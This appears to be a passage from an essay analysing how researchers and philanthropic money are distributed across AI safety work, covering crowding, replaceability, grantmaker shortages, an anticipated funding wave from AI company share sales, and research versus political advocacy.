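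More recent figures suggest the same imbalance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that somewhere in the mid-hundreds of people will finish governance and policy programmes, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026. It found 15 to 20 such programmes, more than Clay's three, probably because it included part-time programmes and ones that train policy researchers.

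Clay argues that the imbalance sustains itself. Students see research fellowships first and assume they are the way into the field. People who complete the fellowships can then show employers more evidence of commitment, which also helps them get jobs outside research. A commenter with long experience of hiring partly disagreed. For a senior management post, they would choose a former research fellow over an experienced manager with a business degree, because they could teach the researcher to manage people but could not teach the manager enough to set technical priorities. Some of the emphasis on research may therefore reflect what employers need.

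All this concerns kinds of work, but the crowding correction compares scenarios. The two are connected because fellows usually work on something their mentor knows. If 550 new fellows divided in the same proportions as the people now able to mentor them, 500 would join A and 50 would join B, and A would still be ten times as crowded. The best split of all 1,100 people would put about 183 on B, so about 133 of the new fellows should have gone there rather than 50. A scenario that needs lawyers or political organisers would gain even fewer people from programmes that mostly select for technical research.

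Correcting this later is hard. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) points to the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and concludes that these make well-planned training and recruitment more important. In AI safety, programme directors therefore have more influence over crowding than most individual applicants do, because they decide which mentors to invite before anyone applies.

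### Replaceability

Someone who takes a job may add little if another applicant would have done it nearly as well. Effective altruists call this replaceability. It is easy to confuse with crowding, because both lower the value of joining a popular field. Crowding reduces how much good one more researcher's work would do, while replaceability reduces how much more work gets done when a particular person takes a particular post.

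Ignoring what the rejected applicant does instead, the work a newcomer adds, as a share of one researcher's output, is

q + (1 − q) × d

where q is the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and d is the newcomer's advantage over the runner-up as a share of the newcomer's own output. If q is 10% and the runner-up would be 80% as productive, the newcomer adds 28% of a researcher. Hazem's calculator used a similar figure, 30%.

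Replaceability strengthens the crowding correction when crowded topics also have more good applicants for each post. Suppose these figures apply to A, while on B half the posts would otherwise stay empty and the other half would go to runners-up who are half as productive. Someone who takes a post on B then adds 75% of a researcher on average. After correcting for crowding, one more researcher is worth 0.002 units on A and 0.004 on B, or twice as much. If we also account for replaceability, the newcomer adds 0.00056 units on A and 0.003 on B, or more than five times as much.

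Double counting happens when a researcher makes both deductions for the same applicant. Suppose a researcher lowers their estimate for a project on A because another applicant would do it anyway, then multiplies the result by 28% because that applicant would otherwise have had the job. Forecasts of crowding can lead to the same mistake if the expected headcount already includes the person who would have filled the post and the newcomer subtracts that person's work again.

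The rejected applicant's next job can matter as much as the post itself. Suppose two people are equally good, and one takes the only post on A instead of an outside job worth 0.0001 units. This adds nothing to the work on A, because the other applicant would have done the same work. But if the rejected applicant has a 50% chance of finding an unfilled post on B, and otherwise takes the outside job, the expected gain is about 0.00195 units. Someone who treats every replaceable job as worthless leaves out this gain, which is slightly more than the gain from filling a post on A that would have stayed empty.

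Competition for places does not show how replaceable people are. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet many also tend to admit fewer people than they have room for. Generalist jobs, such as running an organisation's operations, may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's standard, so a strong candidate could be very hard to replace.

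Where employers do have several good candidates, the person they choose may be hardly better than the runner-up, because even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Experienced people can also create jobs instead of competing for them. A research manager who can supervise three more junior researchers lets the organisation hire them, and a founder may create a dozen jobs. About 10% of the people who went through MATS, a prominent research fellowship, before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. How replaceable a founder is depends on whether someone else would have founded something similar.

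### Whether newcomers ignore crowding

Of these causes, the shortage of recent headcounts and the emphasis on training researchers are documented. Overconfidence, career rewards and shared advice are plausible explanations borrowed from other settings. None of the experiments or models above shows that people entering AI safety ignore crowding.

If Nanda is right that safety researchers often overrate neglectedness, some may overcorrect for crowding. A subfield's large size also doesn't prove that its members ignored it when they chose the work. They may have known the subfield was crowded and joined because they thought the work was important or suited them, or because it was the only work on offer.

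A fellowship could test this by asking applicants how many researchers they think work on each scenario and which they would most like to join, then showing a random half an up-to-date count before they make a final choice. If applicants who had underestimated the size of A still chose it after seeing the count as often as similar applicants who didn't see it, crowding probably has little influence on them. The fellowship could also ask where applicants think the next researcher would do the most good. Those who answered B and still chose A would have understood the correction and decided that something else, such as a mentor or a better chance of a job, mattered more.

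## Why grant decisions leave out the correction

Large funders are better placed than job-seekers to correct for crowding. Their staff read proposals from across the field, and they can move next year's money without retraining anyone. They can make the correction without counting researchers, as long as they keep moving money from grants where the last dollar does less good to grants where the next dollar would do more.

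### Equal value from the last dollar

The rule for dividing researchers between scenarios also applies to money. If returns are logarithmic and nobody else funds A or B, a funder with $100 million should split it in proportion to the scenarios' importance, giving about $83 million to A and about $17 million to B, so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good.

In general, if V(m) is the good that m dollars do in an area, the best way to divide a budget satisfies

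V′(m) = λ for every area that gets money

where V′(m) is the good done by one more dollar and λ is the same everywhere. Grantmakers call λ the bar that each grant has to clear. The rule depends on diminishing returns. Two new organisations that each need $2 million to achieve anything could be equally productive at the margin with $1 million each, and both would fail.

A funder that applies one bar to all its grants has already corrected for crowding, so it shouldn't also mark projects down for being in a crowded area.

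The rule applies to everyone's spending combined. If others already spend $200 million on A and $5 million on B, a new donor with $20 million should give all of it to B. The last dollar spent on B would still do 60% more good than the last dollar spent on A. A donor who applied the ideal five-to-one split to their own money would give most of it to A, where it would do less good.

### Choosing among applications

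Grantmakers can only apply the bar to projects they know about. Suppose 100 groups apply for money to work on A and ten apply to work on B, and one in ten of each clears the bar. The funder then supports ten projects on A and one on B. It has treated every application fairly, but its grants still reproduce the ten-to-one split among applicants.

Funders know about this problem. A grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team says that most of the job is getting better proposals, for example by publishing calls for particular research or pitching ideas to promising researchers. A former member of the organization's governance team recalls that spending a week or so on an area nobody had properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities. The governance team paused its open call for proposals partly to free staff for this kind of search. If a week is often enough to find good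 projects, some areas probably have them but get little money because nobody has looked.

An organisation's track record can also mislead funders, because it usually shows average value. Suppose an organisation achieves 40 units of good on $2 million a year and 50 units on $4 million. It averages 12.5 units per million dollars, but the second $2 million added only 5 per million. A new group that would achieve 8 per million looks worse than the established one but is a better use of the next grant. One critic who works on field-building thinks large funders are reasonably good at giving proven organisations second and third grants but struggle to support new ones.

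Coefficient Giving reported that its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and that its team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, the extra $100 million would have done about half as much good per dollar as the last dollar of 2024. But the team had also tripled its staff, so it could examine opportunities it had previously missed, and it was judging its own recent grants. The report is therefore better evidence that there had been too few grantmakers than that returns don't diminish.

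### The shortage of grantmakers

The former governance grantmaker estimated in March 2026, with low confidence and after 20 minutes of work, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion in a year, as the grantmaker expected for 2026, each handles $17 million to $33 million on average. At Coefficient Giving, plausible proposals sometimes waited too long or got rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

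When grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, it makes sense to compare grants by the good they do per hour of assessment. Suppose money spent elsewhere does 1 unit of good per dollar. Renewing a $10 million grant takes 40 hours to assess and does 1.2 units per dollar, while a $200,000 pilot project takes 20 hours and does 5. After subtracting what the money would do elsewhere, the renewal gains 50,000 units per hour and the pilot 40,000. A busy grantmaker should assess the renewal first, although the pilot does about four times as much good per dollar.

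This puts neglected scenarios at a disadvantage, because most of the available projects there are small and new. Hiring more grantmakers would help, and so would giving outside specialists small budgets of their own to distribute. Prizes need less assessment in advance because the funder pays only for results, but few people could specify what would win a prize for preventing a seizure of power.

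### What other funders will do

Funders also have to guess one another's plans. If B is $7 million short, two funders might each supply the whole amount and give B too much, or each might assume the other will pay and give it nothing.

In early 2025 more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from one foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving. This concentration reduces the guesswork, but it also means that one funder's limits affect the whole field. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient Giving also avoids some grants for reputational reasons. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, spending on those opportunities would have to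 grow two- to fivefold to close the gap.

Small donors face the opposite worry, that a large funder will respond to their gift by giving less. Effective altruists call this "funging". If a donor's dollar does v units of good at an organisation and the large funder withdraws a fraction f of a dollar in response, the gift is worth

(1 − f) × v + f × λ

where λ is the good the large funder does with the money it saves. With v at 3, λ at 1 and f at 80%, the gift is worth 1.4 units instead of 3. tlevin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, argues that small donors can still reduce risk in several ways and don't merely displace major donors' money. The formula suggests one way, which is to support work the large funder can't pay for, where f is zero.

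### Money that has not arrived yet

A grant's value depends on how much everyone will have spent by the time the work matters, so funders need to forecast crowding as well as measure it. Forecasting became harder when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. If 1% did, spread over ten years, that would be $112 million a year, a little less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. At 10%, it would be eight times those grants.

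Other money may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

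Suppose funders have spent $100 million on a problem and a wave of new money would add $400 million. Under logarithmic returns, if the wave comes and would have funded the same work, a dollar given today is worth only a fifth as much as it otherwise would be. If the wave has a 50% chance of coming, the dollar keeps 60% of its value on average. Using the expected total of $300 million would leave it with only a third, which overcorrects because it understates how valuable the dollar would be if the wave never came.

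Early funding can gain value if it prepares projects to use later funding. Suppose a $250,000 grant has a 10% chance of creating an organisation that could use $20 million of the new money 50% more productively than the next-best option. If the wave comes, the expected gain is equivalent to $1 million, four times the grant. If the wave has a 50% chance of coming, the expected gain is $500,000, still twice the grant, not counting anything the organisation achieves in the meantime.

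The MATS fellowship shows that such growth is possible. Coefficient Giving first supported it in 2019 with $250,000, when it was a side project of Stanford students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 each. But people tell this story because MATS succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how the average small grant turns out.

Preparation can also be practical. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, secured investments to build a supply chain for many more phones before the expected donations arrived. The equivalent in AI safety might be training research managers or founding an organisation to work on a scenario that no existing one covers.

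Preparing slowly may be cheaper than expanding in a rush. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* examines the five-year doubling of the US National Institutes of Health budget. It finds that the data are consistent with the surge achieving less than a gradual increase might have, though this is hard to establish. Adding people and equipment takes time, so a sudden increase in money raises costs. For the same reason, returns to an AI safety wave could fall more steeply in its first year than later.

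Preparing for money that never comes also does harm. A forum commenter recalled that when the FTX Future Fund appeared in 2022, many people quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations. The fund collapsed within months, leaving more people competing for the same amount of money as before. The new wealth carries a similar risk, since much of it is shares in AI companies. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of those companies increasingly depends on their valuations.

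The wave of funding will also reach some kinds of work more easily than others. Anthropic plans a separate public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue inside the company. Donors who expect the wave to skip political work have little reason to discount their gifts to that work.

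### Technical research or political advocacy

Sophie Kim made a similar case in a 2026 forum post, "stop donating to AI safety research* (*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead)". Kim argues that large funders already support research generously but can't or won't support political work, so individual donors should. In 2025, Redwood Research received a grant of about $37 million and MATS nearly $40 million. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million. Kim adds that companies can ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it.

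The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of American nonprofit. Donations to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible, but it can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. In Kim's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity pays $658,750 after tax. Giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor the same, so advocacy has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Gifts below 0.5% of the donor's income get no federal deduction, so they cost the same whichever kind of nonprofit receives them.

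Michael Dickens's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) also calls policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. Dickens broadly agreed but thought the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status. Advocacy charities such as PauseAI and Palisade can receive deductible donations and are short of money too, because most big funders dislike that kind of work. Kim replied that the funding gap was still largest for 501(c)(4)s, and that many funders face structural barriers to supporting them. Dickens wasn't convinced that those barriers explained much of the shortage.

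Kim had found only three policy grants among the 158 listed for Coefficient Giving's AI fund in 2025, but in another reply a commenter named five more from the grants above $1 million alone, including one to the research centre GovAI. Kim conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" hadn't been a robust method, but thought all five had gone to 501(c)(3)s. Those grants weaken the claim that large funders neglect policy, but not the claim that they neglect lobbying.

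The small lobbying budget also makes the next dollar look more valuable than it probably is. Kim mentions a $20 million contribution from Anthropic to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for safety laws. Including it raises the safety side's budget to about 65 times the $310,000 figure.

Opponents' spending also matters. Suppose the chance of passing a law equals the safety side's share of all lobbying money, and the other side spends $105 million. An extra $1 million adds about 0.95 percentage points when the safety side has $310,000, and 0.67 points when it has $20 million. Its value falls by less than a third, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall by 98%. Being small brings little advantage in this model because the first dollars face the same well-funded opposition as later ones. The model is crude, and technology companies lobby on much besides AI safety, but it suggests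 that donors can't treat advocacy like an untouched research topic, and that advocacy could absorb a lot of money before returns fell far.

Donors should see the neglect of advocacy as a better sign if funders avoid it because of legal limits and fear for their reputation than if they avoid it because of poor past results. Both kinds of reason may apply, since one supporter of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, blamed its shutdown on both the group's hiring mistakes and funders who set too high a bar for advocacy.

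One commenter with five or six years of lobbying experience looked for AI safety jobs in Britain for up to a year and found only one or two suitable ones. This is one person's search in one country, but if it is typical, more money could put experienced people to work quickly, whereas research organisations often lack people to supervise newcomers.

### The cost of moving scientists

Money for an empty area achieves little until someone works there. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH data to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics, and also sets aside money for calls on specific topics. Staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. The calls are therefore an attempt to correct for neglect.

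Myers compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier publications to measure how far they would have to shift their research, then examined who applied. Across 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800. One standard deviation more similarity to a scientist's past work raised that chance three to nine times as much as one standard deviation more money, depending on the version of the model. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

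According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to shift direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This shift is small. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

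These scientists did respond to crowding. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, reports that they treated one more competitor for a grant as equivalent to the grant being about $80,000 smaller. He also reports that many returned to their old interests when the grant ended, so the agency had to keep paying if it wanted scientists to keep working in the area.

The cost of moving researchers into a neglected area can cancel the benefit of working there. In the running example, the next researcher does twice as much good on B as on A. If hiring that person for B costs four times as much, a dollar spent on B does half as much good as a dollar spent on A. But the extra cost may be temporary. If the researcher costs four times as much for two years and the ordinary amount for the next six, the average cost is 1.75 times the ordinary one. B is then slightly the better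 investment, provided the researcher doesn't go back to A after the first two years.

Targeted calls may still be worth the extra expense, since Myers finds that more productive scientists apply for them. The fourfold figure also probably overstates the cost in AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000, while many safety researchers need little more than computing power, and most are early in their careers.

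*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even at the start of a career, applicants who change discipline face a penalty in PhD admissions. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to publish exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. Paying an established researcher to mentor newcomers on B might therefore help more than offering the newcomers larger grants.

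According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), researchers use larger grants to expand existing projects and are more likely to explore new directions with smaller ones. A funder trying to fill an empty area could start with many small grants and give more money to the projects that work, although each grant would take up grantmakers' scarce time. It could also look for people who can keep their methods when they change scenario, since they would probably need much less money to move than someone who had to learn a new field.
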